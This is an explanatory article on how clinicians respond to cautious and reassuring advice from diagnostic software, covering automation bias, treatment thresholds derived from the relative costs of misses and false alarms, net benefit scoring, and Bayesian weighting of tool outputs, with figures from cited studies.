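# Unequal error costs and the acceptance of cautious automated advice in diagnosis

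## What cautious advice is and what it means to follow it

Diagnostic decision support is software that estimates how likely a patient is to have a disease, or recommends what to do next, and leaves the decision to a clinician. Hospitals use it to read mammograms and to warn of sepsis, and family practices use it to pick out patients who may have cancer. Its advice can lead to too little care or too much, and these errors seldom do equal harm. A missed cancer can kill the patient, while an unnecessary referral usually leads to some worry and an unpleasant test. Clinicians know this, so they may follow a tool more readily when it recommends a referral, test or treatment than when it advises against one. Studies conflict on whether they do, and whether they should is a separate question.

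Two family doctors in England each see a patient with bowel symptoms. The first thinks the symptoms are harmless and is inclined not to refer the patient, but then the risk calculator on her screen shows a chance of cancer high enough to warrant a referral. The second is inclined to refer, but then the calculator shows a chance too low to warrant one. Which doctor is more likely to change their mind?

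Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, tested almost this situation with 157 general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors). Each GP read 20 written cases of possible bowel cancer, estimated the risk, and rated how likely they were to make an urgent referral. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise both answers. The odds of a GP changing the referral answer were almost three times as high when the GP's own estimate was below the algorithm's as when it was above. This suggests that the first doctor is more likely to change their decision.

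Complete reversals, though, were rare. Out of 3,140 responses, 48 changed from not referring to referring and 47 changed the other way. These counts are similar mostly because GPs initially leaned towards referral far more often, in 2,177 responses compared with 545 against. They reversed about 9% of their initial leanings against referral and about 2% of those towards it. These percentages are rough because they include cases where the algorithm gave the doctor no reason to change.

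### Four outcomes and the numbers that describe them

A yes-or-no diagnosis by a clinician or a tool has four possible outcomes. A true positive is a correct judgment that a patient has the disease, and a true negative is a correct judgment that a patient does not. A false negative, or miss, is a judgment that a patient does not have the disease when they do. A false positive, or false alarm, is a judgment that a patient has the disease when they do not.

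The Epic Sepsis Model supplies a real set of figures. Hundreds of American hospitals used this program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports a later check on 38,455 hospital stays, which found a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Together those figures imply that about 66 patients in every 1,000 had sepsis. Spread over the four outcomes, 1,000 such patients look like this:

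| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 true positives | 159 false positives | 181 |
| No alert | 44 false negatives | 775 true negatives | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags, here 22 of 66. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it leaves unflagged, here 775 of 934. Both are defined by the patient's true condition, which the clinician does not yet know. The clinician can see whether the tool has flagged the patient, so the predictive values are the useful quantities. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease (22 of 181, or 12%), and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not (775 of 819, or about 95%).

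Predictive values depend heavily on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. On a ward where 300 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right in about 45% of its alerts. Low prevalence can also make a negative predictive value look more reassuring than it is. The program missed two-thirds of the cases, yet its negative predictive value was 95%. A clinician who ignored it could already assume that 93% of these patients were free of sepsis, so the absence of an alert added only two percentage points.

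When these terms describe advice, the four outcomes apply once to the tool's output and again to the clinician's final decision. A tool's miss harms the patient only if the clinician misses the disease too. A false positive is also not necessarily a bad decision. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for England, considers urgent referral appropriate once the risk of cancer reaches 3%. Of 100 patients at exactly that risk, 97 will turn out not to have cancer, but all 100 referrals are appropriate by NICE's standard. Such a figure is a treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which acting does less expected harm than not acting. Few GPs seem to have NICE's threshold in mind. Of the 94 who left comments for Kostopoulou and colleagues, only four mentioned it.

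### Cautious advice is not always advice to act

Cautious advice is advice to take the option that guards against missing a disease, such as recall, referral, testing, admission or treatment. Reassuring advice is advice that no disease is present or that no further action is needed. The first doctor in the example received cautious advice and her colleague received reassuring advice. Reassurance often comes without a message, as when a sepsis monitor gives no alert or a program leaves a mammogram unmarked.

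In cancer referral, the cautious option is to act by referring the patient, and the harms of doing so are modest. Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, mention the pain and stress of unnecessary investigations and the longer waiting lists that other patients may face. Treatment is harder to classify as cautious, because prescribing a drug to prevent one harm can introduce another. Antibiotics can cause allergic reactions and breed resistant bacteria, anticoagulants can cause bleeding, and antidepressants can trigger mania in patients with undiagnosed bipolar disorder.

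Accepting cautious advice can harm a patient when the advice is wrong, as happens with automated readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. According to *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, clinicians in one study accepted automated readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulation. A doctor who accepts such a reading guards against the stroke that untreated fibrillation can cause, but puts a patient with a normal rhythm at risk of bleeding. The article also warns that language models may prompt doctors to start HIV drugs too early in a patient with a cryptococcal infection, where the careful course is to wait.

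Cautious advice is sometimes advice to do less. Electronic prescribing systems show an alert when a medicine looks dangerous for the patient, and a doctor who follows the alert does not prescribe the medicine. The alert is cautious in the ordinary sense because it guards against a missed drug interaction or a wrong dose. If the alert is wrong, the patient goes without a drug they need.

If psychiatrists follow a tool's advice to start a drug more often than its advice to hold off, they may be guarding against untreated illness, or they may simply prefer doing something to doing nothing. A count of accepted recommendations cannot show which. To call the advice cautious, one has to name the harm it guards against and compare it with the harm the recommended step can do.

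### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

In their systematic review *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automation. People with this bias tend to follow automated advice, or trust the absence of an alert, despite evidence that the tool is wrong. Following wrong advice is an error of commission, and overlooking a problem because the tool did not flag it is an error of omission.

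Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both errors in one experiment. They asked 120 medical students in their last two years of training to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. The system flagged the dangerous medicine correctly in some scenarios, gave no alerts in others, and in the rest failed to flag it and flagged a safe one instead. The students missed the dangerous medicine 49.1% of the time with no alerts and 77.8% of the time when the system checked for errors but failed to flag it. They left out the safe medicine in 64.3% of the scenarios with a false alert, compared with 7.4% of those with no alerts.

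The experiment supports the word "bias" better than most experiments do, because the students had a drug reference on the same screen and the researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong, that they should always check, and that the reference took precedence over the alert. The students were not experienced prescribers, and no real patient was at risk. They also used some judgement, overriding correct alerts in 8.3% of scenarios and declining to follow false ones in about a third.

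Both cautious and reassuring advice can lead to errors of commission. A doctor commits one by following cautious advice when a false alert leads them to admit a healthy patient, and by following reassuring advice when a mistaken "normal" leads them to discharge a sick one. Errors of omission occur only when the reassurance is silent, meaning that the system gives no alert.

A wrong decision that follows wrong advice does not always show bias. If a tool is usually right and the clinician cannot tell when it is wrong, following it is sensible, though it will sometimes lead to an error. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with written advice. The advice was wrong for two of the X-rays, and diagnoses were much less accurate on those two. Because every X-ray came with advice, the experiment cannot show how many of the physicians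 would have been wrong without it.

An experiment with radiologists shows that following advice and approving of it are different things. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as the work of an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice with the AI label as poorer in quality, but the label made no significant difference to the accuracy of their diagnoses. Algorithm aversion is distrust of advice because it comes from a machine, and algorithm appreciation is a preference for such advice. The radiologists showed aversion in their ratings but, as far as the experiment could detect, not in their decisions.

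Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and discount good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with the language model GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Physicians using the model may have scored lower than the model alone because they dismissed correct suggestions or asked it poor questions, but the trial measured neither.

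Some clinicians discount advice before seeing it. In the 2022 referral study, 19 of the 47 GPs who had a cancer-risk calculator in their practice's records system never used it.

### Unequal costs, readier acceptance, excessive acceptance

The two family doctors raise three claims that people tend to conflate: one of the two errors is worse than the other, clinicians accept cautious advice more readily than reassuring advice, and they accept cautious advice more than they should.

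Whether the errors have unequal costs depends on the harm they do and how people value it, not on whether a diagnostic tool exists. GPs believe the costs are unequal for cancer. Kostopoulou and colleagues (2025) asked 200 GPs to rate, on separate scales from 0 to 100, how bad it would be to refer a patient who should not be referred and to fail to refer one who should. The GPs rated the failure to refer worse by a median of 65 points. Ratings for a drug with serious side effects might be quite different.

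Testing whether clinicians accept cautious advice more readily requires cases in which they disagree with the tool. A doctor who had already decided to refer, and then sees a recommendation to refer, agrees with the advice without having followed it. The switch rate is the share of cases in which a person whose first judgement conflicts with the advice changes it to match. Raw counts of switches can be misleading. In the 2025 study, GPs moved away from referral 268 times and towards it only 176 times, but they had initially leaned towards referral in 1,168 of 1,800 responses and against it in 341, so they had far more opportunities to move away from it. Some reports do suggest that reassuring advice is followed more readily. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, an overview of machine learning's risks in medicine, describes automation bias as reportedly strongest when the machine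 advises that a case is normal.

Showing that clinicians accept cautious advice too often requires a standard for how often they should accept it, as well as a measurement of how often they do. Clinicians may be right to follow cautious advice far more often than reassuring advice if misses are much worse than false alarms, or if the tool's warnings are more reliable than its reassurances. Even if they follow both kinds equally often, they may still accept too much cautious advice if most warnings are false and each one they follow leads to treatment with a risky drug.

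Whether GPs refer too many patients can depend on the standard used to judge them. After seeing the algorithm's estimates, the GPs in the 2022 study still leaned towards referral in 68% of responses, although the researchers reported that around half of the cases carried a risk of 3% or less. By NICE's 3% threshold, that is too many referrals. A GP who thinks a missed cancer is worse than that threshold implies could defend many of them.

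## Working out how much worse a miss is than a false alarm

NICE uses a referral threshold of 3% for suspected cancer, which implies that missing a cancer is about 32 times as bad as referring a patient who does not have one. NICE may not have reasoned from that ratio, but any threshold implies a ratio of the harm of one false negative to the harm of one false positive, and anyone who can estimate that ratio can calculate the threshold from it.

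### From two harms to one threshold

Suppose a doctor has to act or not act, with no further test available. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, C_FP the harm of a false positive and C_FN the harm of a false negative. Acting is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × C_FP. Not acting is a mistake only if the patient is sick, so its expected harm is p × C_FN. Acting does less expected harm when

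p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. Dividing its top and bottom by C_FP gives 1 / (1 + cost ratio), so the doctor needs to estimate only the ratio, not each harm separately.

Pauker and Kassirer brought this rule into medicine in the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates their derivation. In it, the harm of a miss, C_FN, is how much better a sick patient fares with treatment than without it, and the harm of a false alarm, C_FP, is how much worse a healthy patient fares with treatment than without it. Missing an untreatable cancer therefore adds little to C_FN, however terrible the cancer is. A doctor's fear of blame for going against a tool's advice adds nothing, because it is not a harm to the patient.

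*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives the example of a urologist who is willing to biopsy up to 10 men to find one high-grade prostate tumour. Nine of those 10 biopsies are unnecessary, so the urologist is treating a missed tumour as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and the risk threshold for biopsy is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Among 100 men who each have a 10% risk, biopsying nobody means 10 misses at nine units of harm each, and biopsying everybody means 90 false alarms at one unit each, so both total 90 units. If the risk is 15%, biopsying nobody causes 135 units of harm and biopsying everybody causes 85.

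With a cost ratio of 1, the threshold is 50%. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, doubt that many men would wait for a 50% risk before agreeing to a biopsy, since that would mean they considered an unnecessary biopsy as bad as a missed cancer. Raising the ratio from 1 to 9 lowers the threshold by 40 percentage points, to 10%, while raising it from 9 to 50 lowers it by only eight more, to just under 2%. Those eight points can matter a great deal in screening and general practice, where most patients have risks of only a few percent.

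### Separate thresholds for testing and treating

Doctors can often test before they treat. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result. Testing is not worthwhile when disease is very unlikely, because most positive results would be false, or when it is very likely, because a negative result would probably be wrong.

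A made-up test shows where the limits come from. It detects 90% of sick patients, clears 80% of healthy ones, and does a tenth as much harm as a false positive. Take the harm of a false positive as one unit and keep the cost ratio at 9. Testing and then following the result has an expected harm of

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) + 0.1

because the test misses a tenth of the sick, at nine units each, and raises a false alarm in a fifth of the healthy. Doing nothing has an expected harm of 9p, and treating straight away has one of 1 − p. Testing beats doing nothing once p passes about 3.6%, and it beats immediate treatment until p reaches about 41%. A more harmful test would narrow that range. If the test did more than about 63% of the harm of a false positive, it would never be worth doing.

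Cautious advice can therefore be right about one step and wrong about the next. A patient with a 5% risk of disease should have this test but should not start treatment without it. A tool that reports only "high risk" leaves the clinician to work out which step the risk justifies.

The rule needs changing when a tool predicts a future event and treatment aims to prevent that event. Patients who have had a blood clot in a vein, for example, may take anticoagulants to avoid another. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that the classic formula then counts the clot twice, once in the probability and again in the harm. They propose treating when the risk of the event exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events that treatment prevents. If an anticoagulant caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of repeat clots, the threshold would be 2.5%, or 5% for a patient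 who thought a bleed twice as bad as a clot.

### Scoring a tool with the same ratio

Sensitivity and specificity do not show whether a tool is worth using, because neither depends on how bad the errors are. Vickers and Elkin addressed this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) with a score called net benefit:

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

N is the number of patients and p_t is the treatment threshold. The last term, p_t / (1 − p_t), is 1 divided by the cost ratio, so with a ratio of 9, nine false positives cancel out one true positive.

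Vickers and colleagues (2016) apply the score to an invented blood marker for prostate cancer. Scaled up to 1,000 men, their example has 250 with high-grade tumours. The marker is positive in 720 men, of whom 220 have such a tumour and 500 do not. The net benefit of three policies, in true positives per 1,000 men, depends on the cost ratio:

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy if marker is positive | Biopsy no one |
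|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −500 | −280 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 63 | 95 | 0 |
| 9 | 10% | 167 | 164 | 0 |
| 50 | 2% | 235 | 210 | 0 |

The marker has the same sensitivity (88%) and specificity (33%) in every row, but using it is the best policy in only one. Compared with biopsying everyone, it spares 250 men an unnecessary biopsy and misses 30 tumours, or about eight biopsies avoided for each tumour missed. Someone who thinks a missed tumour is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy should narrowly prefer to biopsy everyone.

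The Epic Sepsis Model, which gives 22 true and 159 false alerts per 1,000 patients, does better than its poor sensitivity suggests. At a cost ratio of 9, its net benefit is about 4 true positives per 1,000 patients, compared with 0 for acting on nobody and −38 for acting on everybody. At a ratio of 50, however, its net benefit is 19, compared with 47 for acting on everybody. A hospital that believed a missed case of sepsis was 50 times as bad as a false alarm would do better to treat every patient as a possible case than to rely on the alerts.

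Developers can use the same score to choose a tool's operating point, but the score assumes that clinicians always follow the tool's advice. Vickers and colleagues (2016) concede that they don't, and mention an anxious doctor who recommends a biopsy although the predicted risk is low. If clinicians accept a tool's warnings more readily than its reassurances, their decisions will contain a different mix of errors from the tool's output. Developers should then calculate the score from the errors in clinicians' final decisions.

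### Where cost ratios come from

The simplest source is an expert's judgement. The urologist in the 2016 example would set the threshold for a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, can imagine colleagues acting at 6% or 7%, and thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%. A few patients might hold out for 15%, but hardly any would refuse at more than 20%. Thresholds from 5% to 20% imply that a miss is between 19 and 4 times as bad as a false alarm. The urologist defends the 5% floor partly by noting that about 4% of biopsies cause an infection and that the risk of cancer ought to be higher than the risk of infection. But comparing the two risks makes sense only if an infection is about as bad as a delayed diagnosis.

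Ratings of how bad each error would be do not give a ratio either. The GPs who rated a failure to refer 65 points worse than an unnecessary referral might have scored the two errors 95 and 30, a ratio of about 3, or 70 and 5, a ratio of 14.

Researchers can instead estimate each harm from data on health and quality of life. The review *Disutility associated with cancer screening programs* found five studies of false positives in breast screening, with estimates of the loss ranging from nothing to about a quarter of a year of healthy life. If a missed breast cancer took away five healthy years, it would be about 19 times as harmful as a false positive at the highest estimate, and the ratio would grow without limit as the estimate approached zero. Small disagreements about the harm of a false positive can therefore change the ratio greatly.

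In a choice experiment, people decide for themselves how many false alarms they would accept to avoid a miss. For *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (2013), Boone, Mallett and colleagues offered 75 patients and 50 professionals a choice between two versions of CT colonography, a scan for bowel cancer. The more sensitive version found one extra cancer in every 5,000 people but caused more false positives, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The researchers varied the number of false positives from question to question, in random order, and used the answers to work out the most each participant would accept. Three patients could not complete the task, which left 122 people for the analysis.

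The median professional would accept 1,250 extra false positives to find one more cancer. The median patient would accept 4,250, the highest number offered, and 38% of patients chose the scan that finds more cancers at every number offered. The medians were much lower for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, at 6 for professionals and 22 for patients.

The cancer figures are poor evidence of exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The researchers told participants that colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about one patient in 500, so 4,250 unnecessary colonoscopies would cause eight or nine perforations. The professionals' ratio of 1,250 implies a threshold of 0.08%, but the researchers assumed that 0.2% of the people screened had cancer. By the professionals' answers, then, everyone should skip the scan and go straight to colonoscopy. The answers do show that both groups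 think a missed cancer is far worse than a false alarm, and that patients feel this more strongly than professionals.

A newer British experiment produced a far lower figure. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) had 1,018 adults choose repeatedly between two screening programmes and no screening. Each programme's description listed the expected results for 1,000 people over a lifetime of screening, including deaths prevented, false positives and false negatives. In the statistical model of their choices, one extra false negative put people off a programme about 11 times as much as one extra false positive. Because the published coefficients are rounded, the exact ratio could be between about 9 and 15.

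The two experiments' results differ a hundredfold partly because their questions differed. Dennison and colleagues listed deaths separately, so their participants may have thought of a false negative mainly as a delay. Participants weighted a cancer death about as heavily as 140 false positives. Many also declined to trade at all. About two-thirds belonged to groups that the model predicts would choose screening even if it prevented no cancers and no deaths, so an average ratio describes few of them well.

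Payers have to consider money, which the participants in these experiments did not have to spend. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, declined to pay for CT colonography, and Boone and colleagues object that the decision ignored how much people value finding extra cancers. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, a study of testing for heart attacks, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) judge tests against a common benchmark of $150,000 per year of life saved. They also note that doctors who earn money from each test have a reason to set a lower threshold for testing than society would want. Patients, clinicians and payers can therefore agree about a patient's risk but disagree about whether to act on it.

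### Why misses usually cost more, and when they do not

A false alarm often ends when the next test is clear. After a miss, the search stops while the disease continues, and the lost time may be impossible to recover. When a coronary artery becomes blocked, heart muscle starts to die, and the patient can die suddenly or develop heart failure later. Prompt surgery or a stent, a metal tube that reopens the artery, greatly improves survival. But the harm from missing a blockage includes only what treatment would have prevented. Mullainathan and Obermeyer assume, based on clinical trials, that a stent reduces the harm of a blockage by 25%. Similarly, the urologist in the prostate example can use a ratio as low as 9 because most prostate cancers remain curable if the biopsy happens later.

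A miss can benefit a patient if it prevents overdiagnosis. An overdiagnosed cancer is one that would never have made the patient ill, so treating it can only do harm. Suppose 30% of the tumours a test finds are overdiagnosed, and that treating one does five times the harm of a false alarm. Missing 10 tumours then does 63 units of harm to the seven patients whose tumours are dangerous, but spares the other three patients 15 units. The average net harm of a miss falls from 9 units to 4.8, which raises the threshold from 10% to about 17%. The public seems to give overdiagnosis less weight than this. Participants in the British experiment treated one overdiagnosed cancer as equivalent to only about three to six false positives, though Dennison and colleagues suspect that some of them did not understand the idea.

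Invasive follow-up makes false alarms worse. The definitive test for a blocked coronary artery is catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes a thin tube into the arteries and injects dye. The procedure can damage an artery or cause a stroke or kidney failure. When the cautious step is a dangerous treatment for a mild disease, the false alarm can be the worse error. If it is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold for treatment is an 80% probability of disease.

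When specialists are scarce, each referral delays another patient, who may be sicker. Suppose that patient has a 5% chance of cancer, and that delaying a cancer diagnosis does half the harm of missing one. If a miss is 9 times as harmful as a false alarm, each referral then adds an average of 0.225 times the harm of a false alarm, whether or not the referred patient has cancer. This raises the referral threshold from 10% to about 12%. The threshold would rise further if the waiting patients were at higher risk.

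False alarms also accumulate. A test that wrongly flags 3% of healthy people each time would flag about a quarter of them at least once in 10 rounds, if the errors were independent. Dennison and colleagues used 200 to 500 false positives per 1,000 people as a realistic range for a lifetime of screening in Britain. On a hospital ward, the same few clinicians see the alarms repeatedly, and if they start to ignore them, each false alarm makes a later miss a little more likely.

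### Testing too many patients and missing the ones at risk

Even when a miss is far worse than a false alarm, testing everyone is not justified. Mullainathan and Obermeyer examined 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Using only information available at the start of each visit, they trained a machine-learning model to predict which patients would need treatment for a blocked coronary artery. They compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions to order a stress test or catheterisation, and with the patients' later outcomes.

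The doctors tested patients in 2.9% of visits, and about 15% of those tests led to a stent or surgery. On average, testing looked like good value, at roughly $90,000 per year of life saved. But in the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, it cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved, compared with $46,000 in the fifth with the highest. Overall, 62% of tests cost more than the threshold of $150,000 per year of life saved.

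Doctors tested only 38% of patients in the highest-risk group. That alone does not prove a mistake, because doctors can have information that the model lacks. When the researchers added heart tracings to the model, its estimate of risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had them. So the researchers checked what happened to untested patients. Among those with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% died or had another serious cardiac event within 30 days. Some of these patients may have been too frail for treatment, but the researchers had already excluded those with recorded signs of frailty. Among high-risk patients who had not even had a heart tracing, which doctors give to almost anyone they suspect of having a heart problem, the rate was still 4.3%.

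The hospital's work shifts allowed a more direct check, because more patients were tested during some shifts than others, and a patient's arrival time largely determined which shift they got. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were about a third less likely to die in the following year than those who arrived during the shifts with the least. Across all patients, more testing made no detectable difference to deaths. Arrival time is not as good as random assignment, but the researchers found only tiny differences between the patients who arrived on different shifts.

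Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of a serious cardiac event within 30 days reaches 2%. That threshold roughly corresponds to treating a missed heart attack as 50 times as bad as an unnecessary test, although the guideline figure is the risk of later events, not the probability of a blockage. Among the untested patients as a whole, the rate of such events was 1.1%, so even someone who weighed the two errors this way would do more harm than good by testing them all. The same person should have tested many of the high-risk patients whom the doctors sent away.

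An exaggerated fear of misses or payment for each test could explain the unnecessary tests, but not why the same doctors left high-risk patients untested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that the doctors misjudged risk, partly by giving too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain and too little to many weaker clues. Pressing doctors to test less often could make matters worse, because on shifts when they ordered fewer tests, they also tested fewer of the patients who needed one.

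## Telling justified caution from bias

A clinician who follows most of a tool's warnings but few of its reassurances may be biased or justifiably cautious. To tell which, researchers have to calculate how much each piece of advice should have changed the clinician's judgment, then measure how much it did.

### How far advice should move a clinician

The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a patient has the disease divided by the probability that they do not. A risk of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the odds after seeing a piece of advice:

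new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the tool gives that advice to patients with the disease than to patients without it. For positive and negative results respectively, it is

LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

LR− = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Advice with a likelihood ratio of 1 carries no information. The Epic Sepsis Model has a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, which give a positive likelihood ratio (LR+) of about 1.9 and a negative likelihood ratio (LR−) of about 0.81. If a doctor estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 10%, an alert should raise that estimate to about 18%, and the absence of an alert should lower it only to about 8%.

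Whether the decision should change depends on the treatment threshold, t, which is expressed as odds and equals 1 divided by the cost ratio. Cautious advice multiplies the clinician's own odds by LR+, so it should reverse a decision not to act only if those odds lie between t / LR+ and t. Reassuring advice should reverse a decision to act only if the clinician's own odds lie between t and t / LR−. Outside these ranges, the advice should still change the clinician's estimate of the risk, but not the decision.

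Multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio shifts the log odds by a fixed amount. A warning should therefore reverse a decision over a range of prior log odds that is ln LR+ wide, and a reassurance over a range that is −ln LR− wide, whatever the cost ratio.

### Unequal costs do not make a warning stronger

Suppose a developer tunes a tool for caution, giving it a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. Its LR+ is 2.4 and its LR− is 0.083. The ranges in which its advice should reverse a decision depend on the cost ratio as follows:

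| Cost ratio | Treatment threshold | Own estimates at which a warning should reverse "no" | Own estimates at which a reassurance should reverse "treat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% to 50% | 50% to 92% |
| 9 | 10% | 4.5% to 10% | 10% to 57% |
| 50 | 2% | 0.8% to 2% | 2% to 19% |

Both ranges shift down as misses become more harmful, but their widths on the logarithmic scale stay at 0.87 for warnings and 2.48 for reassurances. A clinician who uses a threshold of 10% instead of 50% has already allowed for the greater harm of a miss. Giving the tool's warnings extra weight for the same reason would count that harm twice.

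This tool flags 40% of healthy patients but clears only 5% of sick ones, so its warnings are weak evidence of disease and its reassurances are strong evidence of health. A clinician who gives both equal weight will therefore treat too many patients unnecessarily, even without any special fear of missing a disease.

Some doctors seem to make this mistake. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish GPs written cases of possible urinary tract infection. The GPs estimated the probability of a bacterial infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics, before and after seeing a test result. Some saw the result of a dipstick, a strip that changes colour in urine, and others saw an AI tool's prediction. The researchers gave both sources the same accuracy and told the GPs what it was.

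The dipstick's test for white blood cells has a published sensitivity of 81% and specificity of 58%. A positive result therefore nearly doubles the odds of infection, while a negative result divides them by three. The GPs allowed for this difference when they thought the result came from a dipstick. When it came from the AI, they responded about as much as they should to positive results but too little to negative ones, in effect treating the two as equally informative. They were also more likely to prescribe after a negative result from the AI than after one from a dipstick, but the source made no difference to prescribing after positive results.

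Each type of error had the same consequences whether the result came from a dipstick or an AI, so those consequences alone cannot explain why these GPs treated the two sources differently, even though a tally of their decisions would look like a preference for cautious advice. Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors learn to read a familiar test through training and experience, and have no such habits for a new one. Their study is a working paper and used hypothetical patients.

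### Where the patients lie

Unequal costs can still justify different switch rates, because they determine where the threshold falls among a clinician's patients. Suppose the clinician's own estimates are accurate and range evenly from 0% to 100%, and the tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. Its LR+ is then 4 and its LR− 0.25, so its warnings and reassurances are equally strong. With a cost ratio of 9, the clinician should switch from "no" to "treat" after a warning if their estimate was between 2.7% and 10%, and from "treat" to "no" after a reassurance if it was between 10% and 31%.

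A clinician who followed these rules perfectly would switch in about 76% of cases where a warning contradicted their judgment, but in only 33% of cases where a reassurance did. This is because the low threshold leaves most "no" cases close to it and most "treat" cases far above it. With a cost ratio of 1, the same clinician using the same tool would switch equally often in both directions.

The pattern can also be reversed. If nearly all the patients a GP would send home have risks below 1%, a warning from this tool should hardly ever change the decision, because it can raise a 1% risk only to about 4%. Showing that a higher switch rate for warnings reflects bias therefore requires working out what the rates should have been for those patients.

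One way to separate bias from the mix of patients is to estimate how much weight a clinician gives to each kind of advice:

ln(new odds) = ln(old odds) + w × ln(likelihood ratio)

A weight w of 1 is correct. A clinician favours cautious advice if their weight is larger for warnings than for reassurances, and gives it too much credence if their weight for warnings is above 1. A clinician can do one without the other. For example, a clinician with weights of 0.8 for warnings and 0.4 for reassurances favours cautious advice but still gives it too little credence. The tool's warnings would multiply this clinician's odds by about 3 instead of 4, and its reassurances would divide them by about 1.7 instead of 4.

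Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, estimated a weight of this kind for radiologists reading chest X-rays. In the model that fitted best, the weight on the AI's prediction was 0.29, so a prediction that should have multiplied the odds of disease by 10 would have multiplied them by only about 2. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of about 1.1, close to the correct value. However, the model used a single weight for all the AI's predictions, so the estimate shows that radiologists discounted the AI but not whether they discounted it more when its prediction lowered the odds of disease.

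Agarwal and colleagues also prove that giving advice too little weight, without making any other mistake, never leaves a clinician worse off than having no advice. The clinician sometimes fails to switch when they should, but every switch they make is correct. Giving advice too much weight can leave them worse off than having no advice.

### When the clinician and the tool make the same mistakes

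The calculations so far assume that the clinician and the tool err independently. That means that among patients who have the disease, the tool is no more likely to miss those the clinician misses than the others, and among healthy patients, it is no more likely to flag those the clinician wrongly suspects. This assumption is doubtful when both look at the same image, because a faint tumour may be hard for both to detect.

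Suppose a clinician misses 20 of every 100 sick patients, and the tool tuned for caution misses five. If their errors were independent, the clinician would also miss one of those five. Suppose instead that the clinician also misses four of the five, while false alarms remain independent. When the clinician is inclined to dismiss a patient, a warning from the tool now has a likelihood ratio of 2.0 instead of 2.4, because the tool catches only 16 of the 20 sick patients whom the clinician misses. When the clinician is inclined to treat, a reassurance from the tool is stronger evidence against disease, with a ratio of 0.02 instead of 0.083, because the tool misses only one of the 80 sick patients whom the clinician catches.

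The loss is largest when the clinician and the tool both think the patient is healthy. The tool's agreement should now multiply the odds of disease by 0.33, not 0.083, so it is far less reassuring than the tool's published accuracy implies. Shared false alarms would instead weaken the tool's reassurance when the clinician suspects disease. If the clinician wrongly suspected disease in 20 of every 100 healthy patients, and the tool also flagged 16 of those 20, this reassurance would multiply the odds by 0.25 instead of 0.083.

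Agarwal and colleagues found that their AI and their radiologists made highly correlated errors, but the radiologists updated their estimates as if the errors were not correlated. This may be why assistance made their assessments less accurate when the AI's prediction was in the middle of the range. The GPs studied by Huang and colleagues made a similar mistake with a tool that had already taken the dipstick result into account. The researchers explained to them that seeing the dipstick result as well should add nothing. The GPs still responded almost as strongly as if the two results were independent, and a redundant positive dipstick made them more likely to prescribe.

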